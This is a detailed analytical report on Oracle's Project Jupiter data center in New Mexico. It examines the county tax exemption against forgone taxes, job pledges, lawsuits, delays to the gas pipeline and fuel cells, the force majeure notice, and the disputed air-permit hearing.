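The payments begin in the first year that a data center building operates. The developers expected that to be 2026, but with no power in the finished buildings in November, the first payment will probably come later. Each payment is fixed at $12 million, so if inflation averaged 2.5% a year, the last would buy only about half as much as the first.

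The $360 million and the "$12 million annually to the county budget" are the same money, though WNYC's *Worries over water* lists them as separate pledges. The $50 million for water systems is separate and comes out of the developers' relief from gross receipts tax.

### Payments compared with forgone tax

The New Mexico Legislature's *Data Centers* (2025), a presentation to a legislative committee, compares the yearly payment with the tax on the empty site. It values 1,200 acres of bare land at $4,025 an acre and puts the tax at $55,427 a year. By that comparison, the county and other local bodies gain $11.9 million a year.

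The same figures make it possible to estimate the tax on the finished campus. The land is worth $4.83 million, so the tax equals about 1.15% of its value. The presentation divides the $165 billion into $21 billion of real estate and $144 billion of equipment. Applying the 1.15% rate gives:

| Property taxed | Estimated tax a year | The $12 million payment compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| Empty land | $55,427 | 217 times as much |
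| Real estate worth $21 billion | $241 million | 5% |
| First $50 billion of investment | $574 million | 2% |

The second row probably explains why the legislative presentation describes a 95% tax exemption, while the county's memorandum provides for a 100% one. A $12 million payment is almost exactly 5% of the estimated tax on the real estate, so the presentation seems to count the payment as the remaining 5% and leave out the equipment.

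Over 30 years, the developers would owe about $7.2 billion in tax on the real estate alone if its value and the tax rate stayed constant. Servers lose value quickly and need replacing, so the developers would never owe tax on all $144 billion of equipment at once. If each purchase lost its value evenly over five years, tax on the equipment would add about $4 billion. The $360 million would then be about 3% of the roughly $11 billion in tax it replaces.

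The true figure would be lower, because buildings lose value too and because New Mexico limits how fast property tax revenue can grow. That limit would lower local tax rates after such a large addition to the tax base, so residents would receive part of the benefit as lower tax bills instead of extra public spending. Even with these corrections, the forgone tax would probably be far more than $360 million. WNYC also puts it "in the billions".

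Gross receipts tax brings in more money during construction. The presentation estimates $1.1 billion in tax on $17 billion of construction. The developers would get $478 million of that back, leaving $626 million for the state and county. Oracle (2026) gives a similar figure of more than $600 million and attributes it to a study by the state's Economic Development Department.

The presentation does not include the possible tax on equipment. Under the memorandum, the county would help the developers get gross receipts tax exemptions for eligible property. At the combined rate of about 6.5%, exempting all $144 billion of equipment would be worth $9.4 billion over 30 years, although some of the equipment might have qualified for other exemptions.

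Whether the county made a good bargain depends on what the developers would have done without the tax break. Before the vote, they threatened to take the project elsewhere. If they meant it, the county gained $12 million a year and gave up only the small tax on empty land, but if they would have built in Santa Teresa anyway, it gave up billions. The site's cheap gas and available land gave them reasons to stay, but other places offer both, as well as tax breaks.

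The legislative presentation uses Los Lunas as a favorable example. Since Meta broke ground there in 2015, the village's yearly gross receipts tax collections have grown from $11 million to $40 million, and its population by 20%. Los Lunas is within commuting distance of Albuquerque, so Meta may account for only part of that growth.

### Jobs

In April, Oracle said it expected Project Jupiter to create 4,000 construction jobs and support 1,500 continuing ones "on-site and in the surrounding community". The 1,500 therefore includes jobs off the campus, presumably at suppliers and at businesses where employees spend their wages. Pitcock had earlier written "up to 1,500" continuing jobs.

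In the county agreements, the developers committed to 750 full-time and 50 part-time jobs on the site within three years of opening, with average pay of $75,000 to $100,000. They also expected at least 2,500 construction jobs. They say they would owe the county a higher yearly payment if they missed the target for permanent jobs, which makes 750 a more dependable figure than 1,500. Based on the real estate estimate alone, the forgone property tax would come to about $300,000 a year for each of the 750 full-time jobs.

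An Oracle executive told commissioners that 988 New Mexicans were working on the site in September, 466 of them from Doña Ana County, KRWG reported. Total construction jobs had risen 34% since July. The figures show substantial local hiring, but not what share of the jobs went to New Mexicans, because they do not include the size of the whole workforce.

The state is also paying more than $3 million to train 95 permanent hires, or about $32,000 each, according to D'Ammassa (2026), in *New Mexico puts $3M into Project Jupiter jobs in Santa Teresa*. Oracle said in October that it had awarded more than $994 million in contracts to companies in New Mexico, according to Lopez (2026), in *Oracle awards nearly $1 billion in contracts to New Mexico businesses*. Part of that money will leave the state when contractors buy materials made elsewhere.

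### Lawsuits over the county's approval

Two employees of the Empowerment Congress, Vivian Fuller and Jose Saldaña Jr., sued in October 2025, represented by the New Mexico Environmental Law Center. They argue that commissioners approved the bonds without properly considering the project's effects, including how much property tax the county would give up. The county's attorney replied that voters, not judges, should decide whether the policy was wise.

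Judge Jennifer DeLaney refused to dismiss the case, the Albuquerque Journal reported in *Judge: Project Jupiter lawsuit to proceed*. She also refused to suspend the bond agreements while the case continued, so construction and the tax break could go ahead.

Derrick Pacheco, a Las Cruces resident, filed a separate challenge with help from ChatGPT. Pacheco objected that commissioners had approved the bonds before the planning commission voted on zoning. A judge dismissed the case in June but allowed Pacheco to refile (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico judge dismisses Project Jupiter data center lawsuit*). Pacheco has filed an amended petition.

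The Environmental Law Center also sued, alleging that commissioners broke the state's Open Meetings Act shortly before the vote, according to the Albuquerque Journal's *Environmental group sues county over Project Jupiter financing*. In June an open-government group filed its own lawsuit.

A ruling against the county could end the tax exemption, but it could also void the developers' payments and their pledge on electricity rates, which are in the same leases. The developers would then have to pay ordinary property tax, negotiate a new deal or abandon the site.

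In late October, county commissioners agreed to notify the project's developers of a potential breach of their bond agreement, according to Searchlight New Mexico's *Commissioners to notify Project Jupiter developers of potential breach of bond agreement* (2026). Such a notice does not cancel the agreement, but it can be a first step toward enforcing its terms.

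## Gas supply, equipment delivery and the opening date

The developers need an air permit, a gas supply and working fuel cells before the campus can run on its own power. In early November 2026 they had none of these, although some of the data center buildings were finished.

### The Green Chile pipeline

Transwestern Pipeline Company, owned by the Dallas firm Energy Transfer, plans to build the gas pipeline, which it calls the Green Chile Project. The line would be 17.77 miles long and 24 inches in diameter and would cost about $60.2 million, according to the notice of its application in the Federal Register (2026). The customer is Green Chile Ventures, probably one of Project Jupiter's own companies.

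The line would start at the existing pipeline system of a company called El Paso Natural Gas, though news reports often describe it as carrying gas from the city of El Paso. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's (FERC's) *Notice of Schedule for the Preparation of an Environmental Assessment* (2026) places the whole project in Doña Ana County. FERC has to approve the line because it would be part of Transwestern's interstate network.

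The line could deliver 400,000 dekatherms a day. A dekatherm is one million Btu, so this is about 388 million cubic feet of typical gas.

| Plant | Gas needed (million cubic feet a day) | Share of pipeline capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel cells at the draft permit's limit | 375 | 97% |
| Fuel cells under the October cap | 240 | 62% |
| Abandoned gas turbines at full load | about 640 | 165% |

Transwestern applied in January, when the plan was still to use turbines. At the 35% efficiency implied by Baake's emissions estimate, a full pipeline could have fueled only about 1,700 MW of turbines, which is close to the campus's estimated demand of 1,600 MW. Acoma wanted to install 2,830 MW, so the developers probably never expected to run all the turbines at full power at once.

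Under the cap, the pipeline would have enough spare capacity for nearly 1,000 MW of additional fuel cells. The consumer group Public Citizen said in its protest to FERC that the line's only use would be to supply Project Jupiter. Unless another customer connects, the developers would be either paying for capacity they cannot use or reserving it for expansion.

### Why the state refused a route

Transwestern's original pipeline route would have crossed 0.63 miles of state trust land, according to P&GJ's *New Mexico blocks pipeline segment for Project Jupiter data center*. New Mexico holds this land to earn money for schools and other public institutions. Stephanie Garcia Richard, the state's commissioner of public lands, refused the crossing in March 2026 because the proposal did not meet the requirements for using trust land.

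Energy Transfer asked Garcia Richard to reconsider, and in July she refused again. She cited minimal revenue and environmental concerns, according to D'Ammassa's *NM land commissioner blocks Project Jupiter pipeline again* (2026). She also objected that the pipeline would benefit the project's investors but not state lands, according to KSFR's *New Mexico land commissioner blocks Project Jupiter-related pipeline* (2026).

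The revenue argument fits the purpose of trust land, but a 50-foot strip of that length covers less than four acres, and almost any pipeline across so small an area would earn the state little. Garcia Richard also cited "extreme" burdens on the state's finite natural resources. Four acres of buried pipe could hardly cause those, so the objection makes sense only if it includes the data center the pipeline would serve. She was running for lieutenant governor at the time, so the decision also had a political audience.

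The refusals could delay the pipeline but probably could not stop it. On August 17 Transwestern told FERC that it would move the disputed part of the route onto federal land, according to Longport's *Oracle's "Stargate" Key AI Data Center Natural Gas Pipeline Rejected Twice*. It may also have been able to take a right-of-way across the state land by eminent domain, since the US Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that companies with a federal pipeline certificate can do so. Rerouting avoids a dispute over eminent domain, but federal agencies have to review the new section of the route.

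### A quick federal approval and a slow one

The federal Bureau of Land Management controls about 16 miles of the route. It completed its environmental review in 14 days under emergency procedures that the Interior Department introduced in 2025. Such reviews ordinarily take about a year. The bureau's *BLM issues rights-of-way for Green Chile Natural Gas Pipeline* describes a permanent corridor 50 feet wide, plus another 30 feet during construction.

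Transwestern had also hoped for a fast decision from FERC. It applied under a "prior notice" procedure, which grants approval automatically if nobody protests by a deadline, in this case April 13. FERC's staff protested that day because Transwestern had not supplied a finding from New Mexico's historic preservation office that the work would affect no historic properties. Transwestern had another 30 days to file the finding but did not, so the application moved to a full review.

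That missing document delayed the project by months. In May, Oracle asked FERC to hurry so that the pipeline could open by August 15, and warned that costs would otherwise "increase substantially", according to Nexithon Technologies' *Oracle's 2.45 GW Data Center Is Waiting on a 17-Mile Pipeline* (2026), which relies on Bloomberg's reporting. But on July 24 FERC scheduled its environmental assessment for September 4, too late for an August opening. It allowed 30 days for comments and gave other federal agencies until December 3 to make their own decisions.

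In mid-August, Energy Transfer acknowledged the delay and moved the pipeline's opening to February 1, 2027. *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* (Stan, 2026) linked the delay to the state's refusals. The refusals contributed, but FERC's schedule would have ruled out an August opening even if the state had granted the crossing.

February 1 is also ambitious. If the last federal agency took until its December deadline, Transwestern would have 60 days to build the line. Crews can lay pipe quickly across open desert, but clearing the route, welding, burying and pressure-testing nearly 18 miles usually takes at least two or three months. The date is realistic only if the approvals came well before the deadline.

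### The attorney general's objection

On October 5, New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told FERC that its environmental assessment was inadequate because it left out the data center's effects. *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission's review* (Bowling, 2026) reports that Torrez compared this to studying a car's fuel line while ignoring its exhaust. He argued that the campus cannot run without the pipeline and that the pipeline has no other purpose. If FERC agreed, it would have to prepare a full environmental impact statement, which could take a year or more.

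Torrez is right that the two projects depend on each other, but a 2025 Supreme Court ruling favors FERC. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* held that an agency reviewing one project need not study the effects of separate projects it does not regulate, and FERC does not regulate data centers. Torrez would have to persuade a court that the pipeline and its only customer are not separate projects, and the ruling also requires judges to defer to agencies on that question.

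### A possible second pipeline

Energy Transfer is also seeking approval for a pipeline more than 500 miles long from West Texas to Phoenix, largely to serve data centers. KANW's *Proposed gas pipeline for Project Jupiter data center delayed to 2027* (2026) reports that the plans include a branch called the Red Chile Lateral, 50 feet from the Green Chile line.

If that branch also served the campus, it could reduce the risk that trouble on El Paso Natural Gas's system would stop every fuel cell at once. It would protect much less against local damage, because a single excavation or fire could affect both pipes. When Energy Transfer announced the main line in 2025, it expected the line to open in late 2029, too late for the first buildings.

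### Could trucks replace the pipeline?

Gentin (2026) reported on October 10, in *Oracle to consider delivering natural gas by truck to Project Jupiter*, that Oracle is considering trucking in gas while it waits. A supplier would compress gas from an existing pipeline into tanks on a trailer, drive it to the campus and release it through equipment that lowers the pressure. Gas cools sharply as it expands, so the unloading station would also need heaters.

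Trucked gas costs about four times as much as pipeline gas and involves dozens of trucks a day, according to Nexithon's account of the Bloomberg report. Oracle has supplied a data center outside Salt Lake City with trucked gas for more than a year and also uses it at a campus under construction for OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas.

A large trailer holds roughly 400,000 cubic feet of compressed gas, though designs vary. A tanker of liquefied natural gas holds about twice as much, but the supplier needs a plant that can chill the gas to −162 °C. The table assumes the efficiency implied by the draft permit:

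| Power supplied | Gas (million cubic feet a day) | Compressed-gas trucks a day | Liquefied-gas trucks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 15 | 38 | 18 |
| 400 MW, one of the four data centers | 61 | 150 | 73 |
| 1,600 MW, the October cap | 240 | 600 | 290 |
| 2,462 MW, all installed capacity | 375 | 940 | 450 |

"Dozens of trucks" would therefore supply only part of one building. Supplying the full campus with compressed gas would require a truck every two and a half minutes, day and night. If each trailer took two hours to unload, the site would need about 50 unloading bays. Trucks would be a poor substitute for a pipeline at that scale. Yucca wrote in its permit application, quoted by News From The States, that the fuel cells rely on "a robust natural gas pipeline system".

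Trucking in gas could make financial sense for a smaller load over a few months. If pipeline gas costs $3 per million Btu and trucked gas $12, fuel for one kilowatt-hour would rise from about 2 cents to 8, adding $17 million a month to the cost of running one 400 MW data center. Its servers would probably cost more than $10 billion, and if they lost value evenly over five years, leaving them idle would waste more than $160 million a month. At 1,600 MW, the extra fuel cost would reach about $800 million a year, but truck traffic would become impractical before the fuel became too expensive.

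Trucks would also weaken the project's claims about local air. A modern diesel truck emits around 3 grams of NOx per mile in ordinary driving. If 150 trucks a day each made a 60-mile round trip, they would emit about 11 tons a year, roughly twice as much as the fuel cells they supplied. These emissions would not count toward the plant's yearly limits, because the air permit covers only stationary equipment. If the unloading heaters burned gas, they could need separate approval.

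### Making and installing the fuel cells

Bloom's factories appear able to supply the project if construction is not rushed. In 2025 the company told investors that it would double its production capacity from 1 GW to 2 GW a year by the end of 2026. At that rate, Project Jupiter would take about 15 months of Bloom's entire output, but construction is planned to last much longer. The permit application gave November 2029 as the completion date, according to Nexithon.

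| Installation period for all 2,462 MW | Average pace (MW a year) | Share of a 2 GW factory |
|---|---|---|
| July 2026 to November 2029 | 740 | 37% |
| January 2027 to November 2029 | 870 | 43% |
| January 2027 to December 2028 | 1,230 | 62% |
| July 2027 to December 2028 | 1,640 | 82% |

A six-month delay at the start would hardly matter if the end date stayed in 2029. Finishing everything in 2028 would take most of Bloom's production.

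Other projects also have large claims on Bloom's production. Oracle's agreement for up to 2.8 GW covers sites besides Project Jupiter. The utility American Electric Power agreed in 2024 to buy up to 1 GW, and in January 2026 it committed about $2.65 billion to buy a large part of that. The investment firm Brookfield said in 2025 that it would put up to $5 billion into AI sites powered by Bloom. SpaceX's proposed 4 GW plant in Texas would take two years of output by itself. Bloom also has to make replacement modules. Once Project Jupiter is fully built, replacing a fifth of its modules each year would take about 490 MW of production, or about a quarter of a 2 GW factory's annual output.

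Bloom's April announcement does not amount to a firm order for the whole plant. The 1.2 GW that Oracle had under contract would cover less than half of the installed capacity, even if all of it went to Project Jupiter. American Electric Power's price suggests that fuel cells for the whole plant would cost at least $7 billion.

Bloom's fuel cells are standard units, so if the New Mexico site is not ready when they are, Bloom can send them to another customer. That makes a delay easier for Bloom to absorb, but Oracle could lose its place in the production queue to other buyers unless its contract reserves one.

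Installation is harder to judge than manufacturing. Bloom has said it got a system running for Oracle in 55 days in 2025, after promising 90. That is impressive for a single installation, but Project Jupiter needs between 7,600 and 8,400 fuel cell servers. If work starts in January 2027, crews would have to install seven or eight every day to finish by November 2029, along with the gas pipes, cables and switchgear that connect them.

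### The force majeure notice

On September 24, 2026, Bloomberg reported that Oracle had sent a force majeure notice to the project's developer, a unit of Blue Owl, which owns STACK Infrastructure. A party sends such a notice to claim that events outside its control may excuse or delay its duties under a contract. Oracle cited possible delays in obtaining power for the site. Most of the details come from one unnamed person, whom Reuters quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project over power delays* (2026).

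According to this person, Oracle is responsible for securing the power and cannot end its lease under any circumstances. This account makes it much more likely that STACK is Oracle's landlord, and it explains why the notice is not an exit. Oracle wants to delay some of its payments if the campus does not open in 2028 as planned.

Under the lease, Blue Owl earns rent of 9% a year during development on the roughly $3 billion it has invested, and it expects about 11% after completion. If Oracle's notice succeeds, Blue Owl would collect the lower rent for longer, and the higher rent would start later but still run for the full agreed period.

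On these figures, Oracle could postpone only a modest sum by paying the lower rent. Two percentage points on $3 billion is $60 million a year, or $5 million for each month of delay. Oracle must also pay the cost of the project's debt, and the notice does not appear to change that. Banks have lent $18 billion for the campus. At 7% interest, the full amount would cost about $1.3 billion a year, more than 20 times the rent Oracle could postpone.

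Oracle called force majeure notices "commonplace in developments of this scale" and said they do not by themselves establish a delay (Sunil, 2026, *Oracle invokes ‘force majeure’ to shield itself from data center issues*). It said that it was fully committed to New Mexico and that Project Jupiter was on schedule. Blue Owl said the notice did not change the financial commitments to the project. Oracle's explanation is plausible, because contracts often require a party to give notice soon after a problem appears or lose the right to rely on it. But Oracle probably would not have protected that right unless it thought a serious delay was possible.

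The claim's success would depend on the wording of the lease, which the companies have not published. Oracle could argue that it controls neither the state's refusals nor FERC's review. Blue Owl could answer that part of the delay came from choices on Oracle's side. Replacing the turbines with fuel cells in April required a new air permit application, and Transwestern lost its fast approval by failing to file a document. A court might treat a supplier's mistake differently from a government refusal.

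### How investors reacted

Oracle's shares fell about 4% on the day of the report. They had dropped by as much as 5% in August, after news of the pipeline delay. The brokerage William Blair thought the notice would add to worries about power and permits for AI projects but have little short-term effect on Oracle, because Project Jupiter contributes no revenue in fiscal 2027. Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two chief executives, had told analysts two weeks earlier that the project would not affect the company's forecasts for that year. That fiscal year ends in May 2027, so neither statement is evidence that the campus will open on time in 2028.

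The lenders' position looks more worrying. Sunil cites a Financial Times report that the $18 billion of debt was trading at "stressed" levels, meaning that buyers would take it only at a steep discount. A bank that had planned to sell part of its loan would have to keep it or sell at a loss. If Oracle must pay the debt costs and cannot leave the lease, a late pipeline alone should not cause a default. The discount therefore suggests that investors also doubt that Oracle can carry so much debt, or that they trust the lease's protections less than Reuters' source did.

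### When could the campus open?

Oracle has repeatedly said that Project Jupiter is on schedule, but the companies' dates refer to different events:

| Event | Expected date |
|---|---|
| First data center building in operation | 2026, according to the developers' 2025 plans |
| First fuel cells start | About October 2026 |
| Gas pipeline opens | August 15, 2026, later February 1, 2027 |
| Campus comes online | 2028 |
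| Fuel-cell plant complete | November 2029 |

The dates for the fuel cells come from the permit application. Nexithon considers them hard to reconcile, but they are compatible if the plan was to start the first units in October 2026 and keep adding more until 2029. The first three dates in the table have already slipped or passed, so Oracle's statement can be true only of the later dates.

Work on the buildings is well ahead of work on their power supply. A photograph accompanying Gentin's report shows crews working near the cooling equipment during a press tour in mid-October, when construction of the microgrid had not begun.

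The air permit now seems a greater obstacle than the pipeline. The application allowed two or three months between the expected permit decision and the first startup. To use gas on February 1, the developers would therefore have needed a permit by about November, but in November they asked to delay the hearing. The pipeline could be delayed several more months without affecting the startup of the first fuel cells. Trucked gas would help only if the fuel cells were ready before the pipeline, which looked unlikely by then.

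A partial opening in 2028 remains feasible. A 400 MW data center would need about 615 MW of fuel cells to have the same share of spare capacity as the full plant. At the pace needed to install the full plant between January 2027 and November 2029, crews would install 615 MW in about nine months. If the state issued the permit in mid-2027, the first building could have full power in the spring of 2028, and some of its computers could start earlier. Powering all four buildings by the end of 2028 would require roughly twice that pace.

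Oracle can limit the cost of waiting by buying servers later or sending them to other sites. The finished buildings are harder to put to other uses, and interest on the construction loans accrues whether or not the buildings have power.

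## The air permit and the court challenges

Yucca Growth Infrastructure cannot legally start building the fuel-cell plant until New Mexico issues an air permit. In a May 27 letter to the company, the New Mexico Environment Department (2026) quoted the state rule that "no construction, modification, or installation shall begin prior to issuance of the permit". By early November the department had not decided whether to issue the permit, and both it and the developers wanted more time.

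### What the permit decides

The permit would allow a power plant of a specified size to emit pollution up to set limits. It would not approve the data center, the pipeline, the water supply or the county's tax deal.

The New Mexico Environment Department's Air Quality Bureau reviews the application and writes the draft permit. If the environment secretary finds significant public interest, the department also holds a trial-like hearing. Under the department's *Scheduling Order* (2026) of July 16, expert witnesses file their testimony in advance, summarize it in plain language and face cross-examination. Members of the public get three minutes each to speak. Construction unions, the state's Economic Development Department, environmental groups and several individuals without lawyers joined the case.

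A hearing officer runs the proceeding and recommends a decision but does not make it. The secretary, James Kenney, normally decides, but a July 2 notice delegated that power.

Under state rules, the department must deny a permit if the plant would violate an air regulation, would push pollution above a federal or state air-quality standard, or appears unlikely to be completed within a reasonable time. If none of these grounds applies, the department has little discretion to refuse.

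Much of the public argument therefore has no bearing on the permit decision. In its July comments, Oracle estimated that construction would add $384 million a year to the county's economy and that the finished campus would produce $113 million a year. Neither these benefits nor a preference for solar power is a reason to grant or deny an air permit.

Opponents have one precedent for a wider review. In a 2005 case about a landfill in the southern town of Chaparral, the New Mexico Supreme Court ruled that officials had to consider testimony about the combined effect of such sites on the community. But the court based that duty on the state's solid waste law, so opponents would have to persuade a judge that the air quality law imposes a similar duty.

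### Can the state refuse because of greenhouse gases?

A challenge to the air permit based on greenhouse gas emissions alone would almost certainly fail. There is no federal or state air-quality standard for carbon dioxide, and neither the federal limits on power plants nor the stricter federal review applies to this plant's greenhouse gases.

The stricter review would extend to greenhouse gases if the state counted other equipment together with the fuel cells and another pollutant reached the 250-ton threshold. The state's Environmental Improvement Board, which writes the air rules, could also adopt a carbon dioxide limit, but that would take a separate rulemaking and could come too late for this application.

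### A deadline that was hard to meet

The New Mexico Environment Department sent Yucca two rounds of questions in May, according to its *DRAFT 2026 AR Index* (2026). Yucca filed a revised application on May 26. The next day the department ruled it complete and announced a preliminary intent to issue the permit by August 25.

That date reflected the usual 90-day limit for a plant below the federal threshold. On July 2 the department's staff recommended a hearing. A hearing can add up to 90 days, which moved the deadline to November 23. Bowling (2026), in *New Mexico Environment Department to hold hearing for Project Jupiter data center*, linked the decision to high public interest and to complaints about the use of residents' names.

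The parties then fought over the date:

| Hearing date | Days after the July 29 draft permit | Days before the November 23 deadline |
|---|---|---|
| August 17, sought by the department and Yucca | 19 | 98 |
| September 14, set on July 29 | 47 | 70 |
| October 19, set on July 16 | 82 | 35 |
| December 7, set in October | 131 | 14 days too late |

The July 16 order gave the parties 30 days after the transcript for closing submissions and another 15 days to object to the recommended decision. Those 45 days would not fit between October 19 and November 23, even if the transcript and the hearing officer's report took no time. Yucca therefore had reason to want an earlier hearing.

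The deadline was less rigid than Yucca suggested. Christopher Vigil, a lawyer for the department, acknowledged in July that cases typically run past it. Missing the deadline does not automatically grant the permit.

### The hearing officer's reversals

The department appointed Max Shepherd as hearing officer. Shepherd changed course three times in two weeks, each time as Yucca or the department wanted. The fullest account is in a motion by two opponents, the New Mexico Environmental Law Center and the Center for Biological Diversity, titled *Emergency Motion for Hearing Consistent with Due Process Guarantees* (2026).

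On July 27 Shepherd told the parties that the hearing would stay on October 19, because opponents needed time and the plant needed a thorough examination. Two days later he moved the hearing up to September 14. Expert testimony was now due on August 24, the day the department planned to release a record that Vigil expected to run to thousands of pages. Motions to exclude evidence were also due that day, so lawyers would have had to object to testimony almost as soon as they received it.

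Shepherd had also said he would allow discovery, in which one side requests information from the other. The two groups asked Yucca and the department about pollutants missing from the application and about the construction schedule. On August 12 he ruled that he had misread the rules and that air permit cases do not allow discovery. On August 5 he had ordered written arguments about the gas supply, but he canceled them on August 10, the day before they were due, in his third reversal.

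The change of date is the hardest of the three reversals to defend. Shepherd had given detailed reasons for keeping October 19, but when he ordered the change to September 14, he wrote only that the earlier date would best serve all the parties. The other two reversals came with legal reasons that could be correct. Jennifer Bradfute, a lawyer for Yucca, told Searchlight New Mexico that the August 10 order got the law right and addressed errors that another party had pointed out.

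Opponents also objected to Shepherd's remark that the plant could be "extraordinarily beneficial to the state of New Mexico". In the same discussion he warned that if the state approved it without a thorough investigation, "you'll never get rid of it". Together, the remarks are weak evidence of bias. The meeting between Oracle and Governor Michelle Lujan Grisham on the afternoon of July 27 is also weak evidence, because the governor's calendar confirms the meeting but not its subject, and nothing shows that anyone contacted Shepherd afterward.

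New Mexico courts ask whether the circumstances would tempt an average person to favor one side, so the groups did not have to prove actual bias. They also cited a February 2025 agreement in which the state, including the Environment Department, said it "desires the development and construction" of BorderPlex's campuses. The state promised reasonable efforts to process applications on time but did not promise approval. Still, an agency that has declared its support for a project needs to be especially careful in handling its permit.

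Willis (2026) reported in *Project Jupiter hearing officer recuses after groups allege bias* that Shepherd withdrew from the case by August 24, five days after the groups filed their motion.

### Is a hearing premature without a pipeline?

Nanasi's group, New Energy Economy, asked Shepherd on August 4 to dismiss the application. State officials had twice refused the pipeline's original route, and the group argued that a plant with no lawful fuel supply could not be completed in a reasonable time.

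At first Shepherd took the argument seriously. In *Order* (Shepherd, 2026), he asked whether Yucca had another legal source for about 400 million cubic feet of gas a day, and whether it could still build the plant as proposed. The Environmental Law Center and the Center for Biological Diversity prepared a brief supporting dismissal. They added that the critical minerals in the fuel cells are scarce and that Bloom has never supplied a plant this large.

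In *Sua Sponte Order* (2026), Shepherd reversed himself, arguing that New Energy Economy had not ruled out a new route, a different connection or another way to deliver gas. He wanted witnesses to address those facts under oath at the hearing. Transwestern soon changed the route and Oracle began to consider trucked gas, which supported his reasoning.

New Energy Economy's argument also has a practical weakness, because a project this large needs approvals from several agencies, and none could act if each waited for the others. The rules already allow for some delay, since the department may cancel a permit if construction does not start within two years. But a hearing is expensive, and opponents may have to pay for experts to study a plant that never receives gas. The case for dismissal would be much stronger if federal regulators rejected the pipeline or postponed it for years.

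The proposal's size is another reason to doubt the schedule. The New Mexico Environment Department compared it with other Bloom projects. The closest in size, a 560 MW plant approved by Texas, has not been built, and those already operating are far smaller. The department called the technology proven but reserved the right to re-evaluate it.

### The Supreme Court rulings

New Energy Economy took its argument to the New Mexico Supreme Court, which halted the permit process on the night of Sunday, August 23, according to *Project Jupiter air quality permit process paused* (Davis, 2026). The same night, the court issued a second emergency order about the well that supplies water for construction. In that case, the Center for Biological Diversity accused the state engineer of illegally approving the well without first holding a public hearing.

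Yucca asked the court to let the lawyers keep filing documents and to allow the appointment of a new hearing officer. It warned that a longer pause could make the November 23 deadline "impossible to meet". The justices unanimously refused on September 1 without giving reasons (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico’s top court denies Project Jupiter request*). Nanasi said a developer "cannot manufacture an emergency" and then use it to shut out the public.

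Attorney General Raúl Torrez supported both challenges, arguing that two state agencies had "cut corners", according to KRWG's *NM attorney general files support for petitions challenging Project Jupiter*. In a statement quoted by News From The States, he said that bending the rules for a powerful applicant undermines public trust, whatever the outcome. He specifically criticized the sudden change of hearing date.

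On September 17 the court unanimously lifted the stay and denied New Energy Economy's petition. KSFR's *New Mexico Supreme Court rejects 2 Project Jupiter challenges* (2026) reports that the court rejected two challenges. The second was almost certainly the one over the well.

The ruling let the hearing go ahead but probably did not settle whether the process was fair. Courts are reluctant to intervene in a permit case before the agency has decided, because the losing side can appeal later. By September the most serious complaints were also somewhat weaker, because Shepherd was gone and the September 14 date had passed. Opponents could still raise them in an appeal, but they would have to show that the unfairness affected the final decision.

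### One pollution source or two?

Critics ask whether the state should count the power plant and the data center as a single source. The department would apply the same three tests of industry, control and location that it applied to the turbine plants.

In its statement of basis, the New Mexico Environment Department marked all three tests "N/A". It reasoned that separate companies own and operate the two facilities and that the data center has no equipment that emits pollution. It left open the possibility of a fuller analysis if that changes.

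The critics would probably prevail on two of the tests. The department itself describes the data center as "potentially adjacent". A power plant and a data center have different industrial codes, but regulators often treat a plant as part of the business it supports if it sends most of its output there. This plant would send essentially all of its output to the data center.

Control is harder to judge. Since 2018, federal guidance has focused on whether one company can dictate decisions that affect the other's pollution. A customer does not control a power plant merely by buying its electricity. But Oracle and Yucca proposed the October output cap together, which suggests that Oracle has some influence over emissions. Their contracts would show how much influence it has.

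The answer does not currently affect the total, because the data center has no emissions to add to those from the fuel cells. Yucca told the department that the question was "not relevant" to its application.

Diesel generators at the data center, which Yucca does not expect to need, could push carbon monoxide emissions over the federal threshold, because the draft permit's limit is only 88.8 tons below it. Regulators have usually assumed that an emergency generator could run for 500 hours a year. At that rate, about 46 MW of generators, or 3% of the campus's estimated demand, would use up the 88.8 tons if they emitted as much carbon monoxide as federal rules allow for large diesel engines. The figure would be about 75 MW under the October cap, and higher with cleaner engines.

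The statement of basis lists a separate air permit application that Oracle America withdrew on March 19, 2026, but does not describe the equipment it covered. If the application was for backup generators at the data center, Oracle once expected the campus to have emissions of its own. The department could clarify this by publishing a description of the application.

The state also warned Yucca that if it later added turbines or engines that took the plant over the threshold, the plant could face the stricter federal review as if construction had not yet started. This rule discourages developers from getting a quick permit for a small source and then enlarging it.

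### Did construction start too early?

Nanasi has criticized the developers for building while critical approvals were unresolved. They were working on the data center buildings during that time, but whether this broke the air rules depends on what counts as "construction" under those rules.

The ban applies to a stationary source, meaning a structure or piece of equipment that may emit air pollution. State rules define construction as fabricating, erecting, installing or relocating such a source. The fuel cells qualify, unlike office walls, server halls and electric fans by themselves. But work on the microgrid had not begun by mid-October, and the statement of basis also describes the plant as not yet constructed.

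On the known facts, the developers do not appear to have violated the rule. If the two facilities count as a single source, critics could argue that work on the data center was work on that source. But the data center buildings emit no pollution, and in 2025 the federal Environmental Protection Agency took the position that a company may build the non-emitting parts of a facility before it gets a major-source permit. New Mexico can be stricter, but its rule does not clearly prohibit such work.

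Work on the power plant's own site would be riskier, because laying foundations or gas pipes designed for the fuel cells would be much closer to installing the source than building a data hall is. State inspectors could easily check for such work.

Even if building early is legal, it also puts pressure on the officials deciding on the permit, because each finished building makes a refusal more expensive for the developers and politically harder for the state. The permit rules do not allow the department to count these consequences in Yucca's favor.

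### Notice, translation and public comments

The dispute over notice began with the July 15 scheduling conference. The department told Yucca's lawyers about it around July 10 but did not tell the Environmental Law Center or the Center for Biological Diversity, which say they learned of it by chance. The department's own *Public Involvement Plan* (2026) listed the law center as an interested group, so the omission is hard to excuse. Both groups still attended and argued their case, which limits the harm.

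Before Shepherd chose a date, the department had also sent newspapers a notice for an August 17 hearing. Vigil confirmed this in a July 15 email and said the department would publish another notice if the date changed. The notice did not bind Shepherd, but it gave opponents good reason to think the department considered the date settled.

When one participant complained that the administrative record was not yet available, Vigil replied that anyone could request documents under the state's public records law. A records request is a poor substitute when testimony is due within weeks, because the requester has to know what to ask for and then wait for it.

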